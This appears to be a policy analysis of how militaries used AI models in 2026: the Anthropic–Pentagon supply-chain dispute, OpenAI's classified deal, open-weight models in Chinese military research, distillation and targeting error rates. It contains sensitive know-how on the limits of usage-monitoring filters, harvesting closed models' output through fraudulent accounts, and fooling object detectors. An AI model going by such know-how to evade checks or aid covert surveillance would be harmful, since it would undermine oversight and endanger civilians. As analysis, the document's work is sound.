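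Both sets of Pentagon terms from 2026 leave most military intelligence work unrestricted. Their surveillance limits protect Americans, so an analyst may still use a model to transcribe a foreign city's phone calls. Their weapons limits apply to machines that attack without a human decision, and targeting support comes before that decision. A model may find a launcher, describe it and rank it against 50 others without violating either limit.

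### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for some time before it objected to them. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon had used the government version since March 2025. While the restrictions were in force, a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

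Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

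Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted "any lawful use" terms in all the Pentagon's AI contracts. On 24 February 2026 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government shut a company out of sensitive systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. As Judge Lin later observed, the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

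Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

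### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in two courts. One law, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly and sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

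Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, according to the Clearinghouse's companion entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges did not want to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". Their refusal mattered more for the transfer because it let the Pentagon keep removing Claude.

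On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had no basis for expecting sabotage. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who had been negotiating the contract. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government dropped that argument during the case. It also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The Pentagon had given its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and five days remained when Lin ruled.

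The D.C. Circuit decided the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law covers any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account from a small news site, quotes the court's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

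The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, but the two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a customer dropping a supplier that had refused an essential contract term. The emails support parts of both accounts. The dispute clearly began over the contract term, but the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without forbidding its contractors to do any business with the old one.

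Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in California was also open in October. At the start of December 2026, one of Anthropic's designations was therefore void and the other was in force.

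The scope of the surviving designation is uncertain. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write software for a Pentagon system. But those assurances concerned the designation that Judge Lin has since struck down. A cautious contractor will probably avoid Claude in anything it sells to the military.

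### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that armed forces plan around their tools, and a supplier that reserves a say over lawful uses makes its tool less dependable, even if the supplier is honest. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer with drones approaching a base can't wait for the company to respond. Thayer (2026), who had also filed a brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

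Anthropic cannot access a model that is already running on a classified network, but it trains the updates, and each new version could behave differently. When the company argued that it has no "kill switch", the D.C. Circuit replied that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber".

Anthropic's best argument is that it never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business. It knew how its models fail, considered two uses unsafe, and was willing to give up the contract. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version of Claude before approving it, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

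The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms, but not to call the company a security threat. The D.C. Circuit gave the best defence of the broader measure, arguing that Claude could still arrive inside other companies' products and that checking every use by every contractor would take time and money. Michael did not give that reason in his memo. The government's own conduct also weakens the claim of danger. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, began deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos around April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude elsewhere.

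Judge Henderson pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in both courts supporting Anthropic. If the ruling stands, developers will probably give way sooner, and disputes over usage terms will delay the Pentagon less than this one did.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth broke with Anthropic. It listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

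The contract text OpenAI published allows use "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. The exceptions mostly restate existing rules. For example, OpenAI's system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy itself, and the directive on autonomous weapons cited in the contract does not ban them. It requires testing, senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment", wording that gives commanders broad discretion.

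OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in today's rules, so later changes in law or policy could not loosen it. The published extract only partly supports this. It gives a date for the weapons directive, but refers to "applicable law" and to Pentagon policy in general without a date. The full contract might settle the matter, but the government has released it only with large parts blacked out.

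OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. It runs its own filters, keeps cleared staff on hand, and offers the model only through the cloud. The company says this last restriction rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. This is persuasive for a missile that has lost its radio link, but less so for a drone that stays connected and could receive a target from a data centre. The restriction doesn't affect ordinary targeting support, which already runs in data centres. It does exclude units without a reliable connection, even when their purpose is lawful.

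This arrangement gives OpenAI far more technical control than Anthropic had. Michael had cited Anthropic's supposed ability to alter guardrails as a danger, yet the Pentagon accepted that ability from OpenAI the same week. The Pentagon most likely cared less about whether a company could interfere than about whether it had agreed in advance to all lawful uses.

### Surveillance with data from a shop

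The original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics of government surveillance had long warned that such wording left a gap, because agencies can buy information that they would need a warrant to demand. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought location data from commercial brokers, including data on phones in the United States, and that it did not think the ruling applied to purchases. Wyden has campaigned for a law against the practice.

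If buying the data is lawful, a contract that permits all lawful purposes seems to permit using a model to analyse it. A language model also removes a practical limit on analysis. A person scrolling through a list of 10 million phone locations learns little, but software can work out where each phone is kept overnight, which clinic it was taken to and who was standing next to it. Amodei was referring to this change when he said existing law was not written for AI.

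On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to close the gap. It prohibits the deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal or identifiable information. The new wording improves on the first version and goes beyond what US law clearly requires.

Some searches are still hard to judge under a usage policy. Suppose an analyst buys location data for a foreign port and asks the model which of 5,000 phones were near a certain warehouse. Forty of the phones belong to American tourists. The search is probably allowed, because the analyst did not set out to monitor them. If the analyst then asks where those 40 phones went next, the search looks like tracking, but only someone who knows that the owners are American would recognise it. A filter that reads the request would miss this, because the request contains only device numbers.

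The March update also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, from the agreement, so serving them would require a new one. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency are also part of the Pentagon. On a natural reading, many of the people who study imagery and intercepts full time therefore cannot use OpenAI's models under these terms, although intelligence staff in a military headquarters apparently can. This exclusion could delay more intelligence work than all three of OpenAI's red lines, because it excludes whole organisations and negotiating a second agreement may take months.

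### What the bans cost in time

OpenAI's ban on military use ended a little over 13 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it can't have delayed anyone who wanted that product by more than that. The real delay was probably much shorter, because contracts and security approval would have kept most military users waiting in 2023 anyway. After the ban ended, another 17 months passed before OpenAI's first large Pentagon award, and nearly 32 before ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil. The ban also reportedly didn't cover the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

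Google's pledge lasted nearly seven years but did not stop Project Maven, which had prompted it. Google let its Maven contract lapse in 2019, and other companies continued the work. Because of the pledge, the Pentagon lost one very capable supplier for a time, but Maven had already reached analysts in the field and kept growing.

No public evidence shows that Anthropic's two limits delayed any intelligence task. In his memo, Michael complained that the company had questioned Claude's use in an operation, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. But he did not claim that Anthropic had stopped anything, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use. The dispute did keep Claude off GenAI.mil. Staff there had one fewer model to choose from, but they did not have to wait for one because they already had Gemini.

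General policies probably delay smaller customers more, because they have to ask for exceptions, as they do when a model refuses a task. Nobody has published how long such requests take.

### Watching a network from outside

A developer can enforce a rule only if it learns that someone has broken it, and Anthropic could not detect violations itself on the Pentagon's networks. The government version of Claude has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. If an analyst had broken the contract by using Claude to monitor Americans, the company would not have found out unless someone told it. A monitor of this kind adds no delay, but it protects against misuse only if the Pentagon acts on the scores itself.

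OpenAI has a better chance of detecting breaches, because it runs the filters. But breaches are presumably rare, so most alerts could be false, as in a search for missile launchers in a desert. If military users sent a million prompts, 10 of which broke the rules, and a filter caught all 10 but wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless prompts, OpenAI's cleared staff would receive about 1,010 alerts, of which 1 percent would be real. To sort the alerts, the staff would need to know the purpose of each request, which is seldom clear from the prompt and which a military user may be unwilling to explain.

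If the filters block flagged requests instead of only reporting them, those 1,000 harmless requests could be delayed. At ten minutes each, analysts would lose 167 hours in total, or about 0.6 seconds per prompt when averaged over all prompts. That average is negligible, but a ten-minute delay would be serious if the blocked request concerned an attack in progress. OpenAI has not published how often its filters intervene on classified networks.

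Preparing safeguards delays a model's first use. OpenAI said it initially stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. About eight months passed between its Pentagon award in June 2025 and the February 2026 agreement. The safeguards probably account for much less than that, because the Pentagon already had Claude on its classified networks and was in no hurry for a second model until it broke with Anthropic.

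### Withdrawing the service

Microsoft is the clearest case of a developer cutting off an intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said the unit had used the calls to research targets for air strikes. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

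Microsoft had not caught this itself, although the system had been running since 2022. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking the company's terms. Microsoft does not read its customers' stored data, so its investigators had to rely on business records such as invoices and internal emails, while journalists learned more from people who knew the system.

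On 25 September, 50 days after the report, Microsoft president Brad Smith announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. The military's other contracts with Microsoft continued.

By then Unit 8200 had apparently left. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Recordings are easy to move because any company's storage can hold them. Replacing Microsoft's transcription and translation tools would have taken longer, perhaps a few weeks if the unit used a standard product and a few months if it had built much of its own software around them. No public account shows that its intelligence work stopped. Microsoft's decision probably ended the unit's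 use of one set of services but delayed its surveillance very little.

A supplier's withdrawal takes effect even more slowly on a classified network. If Anthropic had pulled out, it could only have declined to supply the next version. Analysts would have noticed no change at first, then fallen further behind with each new release. OpenAI can act faster because it helps run the service, and it says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. The Pentagon now has agreements with several other suppliers, so a threat to withdraw would carry less weight than when Claude was its only model for classified work.

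How long a customer needs to recover depends mainly on how much it has built around the model. The US Treasury had stopped using Anthropic's models about a week after Trump's order, while Maven needed several months. Unit 8200 had its own engineers, plenty of money and another cloud company available. A small force that rents its storage, transcription and translation from a single supplier would first need a new contract and a new security approval, so it could take most of a year to recover from a withdrawal that Unit 8200 overcame in days.

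## Open-weight models and militaries the developers do not supply

Microsoft could cut off some of Unit 8200's services because they ran on Microsoft's computers. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone who copies its files can run it on their own computer without contacting Meta. Meta therefore can't see the prompts, has no account to suspend and can't take the files back.

Copies are also hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, noted that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose its origin. An American model on a Chinese military network is at least as hard to find.

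### What a licence can still do

Llama's licence forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Such terms restrain companies that Meta could sue or that want to keep doing business with it. Scale AI, for example, could hardly have sold Defense Llama to the Pentagon in breach of them. A Chinese military academy, by contrast, has no business with Meta to lose. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, calls the restrictions "paper tigers", which is fair for the Chinese military but too sweeping as a general claim.

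A developer can also change the terms of its next model or stop publishing weights. The House Homeland Security Committee found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A military that relied on published weights would keep the version it had but gradually fall behind.

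### ChatBIT

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had turned Llama into a military tool called ChatBIT. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the top research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team fine-tuned a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer questions for commanders.

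For fine-tuning, 100,000 records is a modest but normal amount. The US Army's TRACLM used about 500,000 military questions and answers. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in ordinary training, but that comparison is misleading because Meta had already done the ordinary training.

The better reason for doubt is how ChatBIT was tested. Cheung reports that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on scores that compare an answer's wording with a reference text. A model trained on military dialogue can raise such scores just by using military language. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, and Vicuna got it wrong. Some news reports mention 90 percent of GPT-4's ability, but that claim was about Vicuna. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*,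 points out that the ChatBIT paper warned that current language models invent too much for direct use in open-source intelligence. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

Dawn identifies the starting model as Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, but some of Cheung's details fit the first Llama, released that February. The paper appeared in June 2024, so the work, including writing and publication, took at most about 11 months if the researchers started with Llama 2, or 16 if they started with the first Llama. The training itself may have taken days.

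Meta called any use by the PLA unauthorised and said that a single "outdated" version of Llama was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. A few days later, it opened Llama to US military contractors (Fortune, 2024), which allowed them to do roughly what the ChatBIT team had done without permission. Meta's Nick Clegg argued that an open American model should become the world standard before a Chinese one did.

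### Tenders, contracts and working systems

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which gave Chinese military buyers a strong domestic open-weight model. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices for tools built on DeepSeek on the PLA's procurement site over six months, a small number for a site that posts about 25,000 new notices a day. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters saw a dozen such tenders and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all of those seen by the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung's organisation.

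Some requests closely match ordinary intelligence work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system that would translate several languages, extract key information, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. The interest also predates R1. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that in October 2024 the PLA sought models from the Chinese developer Zhipu for a military office network, where staff could adapt them.

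A tender proves only that a unit wanted something. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets, which suggests they were for trials, and the researchers could not tell whether any led to a working system that the PLA adopted.

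Contract awards are better evidence, because a buyer expects to pay for a product. In a separate study, CSET counted 764 AI-related PLA contracts won by companies outside the traditional defence industry, though these cover all kinds of AI. Cheung and Lau report that private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts and that some pilots had begun. The strongest evidence of intelligence use is only a Chinese contractor's claim that it had supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence. Haver considers such use likely but warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate.

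The PLA is therefore probably running open-weight models for some intelligence work, at least in trials. No public source gives their error rates or shows that analysts rely on them. The two House committees, writing in November 2026, did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Performance claims need the same caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, too little for any real assessment. According to Cheung and Lau, some other Chinese experts complained that one DeepSeek model was too large for small vehicles and drones, and that another sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence institutes also criticised tests for using too few samples.

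A military that can download a model still needs time to buy and install a system around it. In March 2025, about two months after R1's release, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek. Many of the earlier tenders gave contractors three to six months after signing to deliver. If the unit had signed at once on those terms, the system would have been due five to eight months after R1's release. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil nearly seven months after OpenAI's announcement. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a deadline and the other a delivery, but it does not suggest a large Chinese advantage in speed.

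### What a three-month gap means

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, so a military that refuses to use Chinese models would be further behind.

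The gap also varies by skill. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its example is a Zhipu model that in September 2026 matched an American model from five months earlier, a gap only slightly shorter than six months. In October the research group Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap for open-weight models at six to seven months.

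For summarising patrol reports, a three-month lag behind the frontier probably matters less than how long a military takes to install a model after its release. The model behind ChatGPT on GenAI.mil was apparently about six months old when Pentagon staff got it. A foreign headquarters that installed the best open-weight model within a month of its release could have had a model closer to the frontier than the Pentagon's.

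General benchmarks are a poor guide to specialised image work. They don't measure how often a model mistakes a farm shed for a launcher, or whether it can interpret images from a new radar. An open-weight model that is three months behind the best closed models in mathematics could be years behind them on images from a sensor its developers had no data from, or ahead of them all if its owner has tuned it on a good archive.

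The three-month figure also applies only to users who can run the best open-weight model. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world. The memory needed just to hold a model is

$$\text{gigabytes} = \frac{\text{billions of parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 140 gigabytes of memory, or two of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. A model with a trillion parameters needs 13 such chips even at 8 bits per parameter. A unit with one desktop graphics card has to choose a much smaller model, so its real gap is wider than three months.

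### Distillation

A closed model can help a military that its developer won't supply, through distillation. Engineers send questions to a strong model, the teacher, save its answers, and train a weaker model, the student, to give similar ones. They need only the teacher's output, not its parameters. MilChat, the missile-site finder from Ankara, was trained partly in this way, on reasoning that GPT-4o had written.

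AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reported that Reuters had reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject. In one paper, members of PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, judged outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. This technique, distillation, is also an ordinary way to shrink a model. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used it to fit an image model onto drones, and Reuters mentions no American teacher model in that case. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how much the PLA has taken from American companies.

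Short answers are easy to copy, but the reasoning that leads to them is more valuable. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes step-by-step reasoning as the most expensive capability to build and the one in which American laboratories have the clearest lead.

Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the Pentagon's advantage depends on commercial models staying ahead, because it builds its most advanced systems on them. Distillation lets rivals copy these models' abilities without the data and computing power that the originals needed, which he says also weakens American controls on chip exports. As evidence, he cites a popular chatbot ranking on which American models' lead over Chinese ones shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent.

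Elbaum is right about the mechanism but probably overstates its power. The ranking doesn't show how much is due to distillation and how much to better Chinese engineering. He also cites a Stanford project that reproduced a model's ability to follow instructions for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama. But the project started with Llama and trained it further on an OpenAI model's answers, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. Distillation is cheap when developers can start from a good model that somebody else has already published.

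Sources disagree about how much leading Chinese models depend on distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had harvested output from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Moonshot denied an American allegation that it had built Kimi K3 this way, and the Chinese government says US companies do similar things. Account monitoring can slow the harvesting, but a developer can't take back output that someone has already saved.

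Elbaum suggests giving the Pentagon temporary exclusive use of breakthrough models before their public release. This would help only if staff could use the models during that period. If the head start were 90 days and staff waited six months for access, as they did with ChatGPT, the public would get the model first.

### Telling civilian and military models apart

Most arms control requires each side to recognise what the other has built. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that foundation models make this unusually hard because they are so easy to switch from civilian to military work. A model that sorts customer complaints can sort intercepted messages after a change of instructions. Rival states may then mistake a military project for a civilian one, or mistake a civilian project for a military one and react to a threat that isn't there.

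Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, looks for signs of military purpose at four stages. The inputs (data, algorithms and computing power) look much the same for both purposes. The finished model's abilities become harder to classify as it becomes more general. Its use in a particular system gives more away, especially if the system includes military hardware. At the deployment stage, he asks how far civilian progress carries over:

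$$\text{conversion rate} = \frac{\text{percentage gain in military capability}}{\text{percentage gain in civilian capability}}$$

If the rate were near 1, every civilian advance would also be a military one. Hickey considered the rate low in 2024. It must now be much higher for office text, since Pentagon staff reportedly use the same ChatGPT as civilians. It still looks low for radar images, because DINOv3 improved little on DINOv2 before fine-tuning.

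#### Export controls

Chips are easier to track than software, but Hickey calls controls on them a coarse tool because they usually reduce civilian and military capacity together. McFaul and Bresnick view the same overlap more favourably. They argue that because the PLA gets its best models from commercial laboratories, slowing the laboratories also slows the PLA. Both arguments can be right, in which case the controls work partly by reducing Chinese civilians' access to AI.

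The PLA still wants American chips. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 H100s, which the United States bans from export to China, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. A PLA colonel told Reuters that the restrictions had affected research "to some degree". But chip controls are badly suited to stopping narrow intelligence tools, because these can be built with few chips. MilChat needed at most eight data-centre chips for training, and other forces could run a finished model of that size on far less hardware.

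#### Arms control

Hickey's template for an agreement is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could count the missiles, read their serial numbers and watch workers destroy them. An inspector in a data centre would find racks of chips, and the operator could replace the software after the visit. Hickey therefore prefers limits on weapons platforms to limits on models.

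That would be easier to verify, but it would barely affect intelligence work. Software that finds and ranks targets for human approval can run in an ordinary data centre, with no special weapon to count. Hickey also proposes that states test each other's models, starting among allies. He concedes that a state might hide the result if its model could spot mobile nuclear launchers, the kind of ability a rival would most want to know about. International forums have barely begun to address this problem. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) argues that they pay too little attention to military uses of open models.

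### Why armed forces want open weights

The features that put Llama beyond Meta's control also make open-weight models attractive to the Pentagon. CSIS argued this in 2024, when California was considering a law that might have restricted such models. If the Pentagon holds the weights, several companies can compete to adapt and maintain the same model. The US Army valued this kind of independence enough to reject a helicopter bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper, because the bidder had not offered all the technical access the Army wanted. If Maven had run on an open-weight model, the Pentagon could have broken with the developer and kept the model.

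Local operation could also shorten security approval. With a closed model, officials may have to certify both the company that makes the application and the one that makes the model. CSIS suggests that if an open-weight model runs on an isolated government computer, they might not need to certify the model's developer. They would still have to test the model.

Engineers who hold the weights can study why a model fails and check that nobody has changed it since the last test. But the weights are billions of numbers, which are harder to interpret than a program's code. CSIS called its evidence preliminary and asked the Pentagon to measure the costs. The US military and its contractors have since shown interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, according to a WIRED report noted in CSET's *In The News* (2026).

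Restricting open weights would now limit the choices of American and allied forces more than those of the PLA, because the PLA can use models from Chinese laboratories. Restrictions could still slow other militaries, but only if Chinese developers also stopped publishing their weights.

### What a poorer military still lacks

A small force that no AI company will supply can start processing text quickly. Downloading an open-weight model and writing suitable instructions might take a week. At the speed measured for gpt-oss-20b, one desktop graphics card could write 10,000 summaries of 200 tokens each in a little over two hours, plus the time the model needs to read the reports. The shortage of chips becomes serious in a large headquarters, where hundreds of analysts may want answers at the same moment.

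Imagery is a harder problem because a force must first obtain images for the model to analyze. A force without satellites has to buy images or fly drones, and a commercial satellite company can refuse a customer just as OpenAI can. A small force also seldom has its own archive of radar or infrared images to train a model on.

Even rich militaries lack enough labelled data, especially for radar. According to Haver, Chinese military researchers also complain that they have too little specialised text for training and that secret documents are difficult to use for it. A poor army may have one advantage if it cares about only a single border and a dozen kinds of vehicle, because it only has to label a few thousand pictures of that area.

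A shortage of skilled staff is probably the tightest limit. The US military can call on engineers from OpenAI and Palantir, but a force that downloads a model has to find its own people to connect it to a drone feed, fix the connection when an update breaks it, and measure how often the model is wrong. Two researchers tuned MilChat, but keeping such a tool in daily use would take more people.

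## Errors, tampering and testing

Even the US military, which has far more engineers than a small force, struggles to measure how often its models are wrong. A model's error rate changes when the model is used in a new place or season, or against a more cunning adversary. People then catch some of the mistakes and miss others.

### New terrain, weather and deception

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested how a network's accuracy changed with time and place. They trained it on older satellite images to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use. It was right about 60 percent of the time on unseen images from the same years, 53 percent on later images, and 32 percent on later images from Africa, which supplied few of the training images.

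Weather had a similar effect on Maven. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, which fell below 30 percent in snow. These figures are now dated, and they don't distinguish missed objects from false detections. But a unit that had tested the software only in summer would have expected at least twice the accuracy it got in snow.

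Commanders still had a good reason to use the less accurate system. An officer of the corps estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, and 30 an hour without it, or one every two minutes.

People can also hide from a detector on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a US test in which engineers spent days training a detector on marines walking around, then asked eight marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. A current vision-language model would probably identify a moving box if someone asked about it, but an automated search for "people" might miss it.

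Decoys cause false alarms rather than misses. A model's recall on real launchers does not measure how often it mistakes an inflatable one for real, so testers need pictures of decoys as well as empty ground. They also need more than one sensor, since a decoy that looks real in a photograph may not in infrared.

Newer public evidence on Maven's field performance is indirect. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, describes a US raid in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, who lost an arm and two friends, said the men inside were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error lay in deciding what the vehicle was doing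 there.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm had risen, with no evidence that Maven had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI automatically makes strikes more careful, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year.

### Invented sentences

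In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's speech model on recordings of English speakers. In about 1 percent of the segments, the model added phrases or sentences that nobody had said. More than a third of these additions were harmful in some way, for example by introducing violence.

One percent sounds tolerable until the segments add up. If a call has 60 segments and each has an independent 1 percent chance of containing an invention, the chance of at least one is

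$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%$$

Speech models have improved since then, but a bad telephone line or an unfamiliar dialect makes errors more likely. Summarising the transcript can add more. Llama 3.3 would have summarised the invented sentence as faithfully as a real one, and about 9 percent of its own answers contained serious fabrications of facts or figures, even when it was given the right passages.

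### When people accept the machine's answer

The usual safeguard is a person who checks the output. Several experiments have measured how well this works, and the results are not encouraging.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to targeting. Volunteers briefly saw pictures and had to decide whether each showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. They were not trained analysts, and no real lives depended on their answers.

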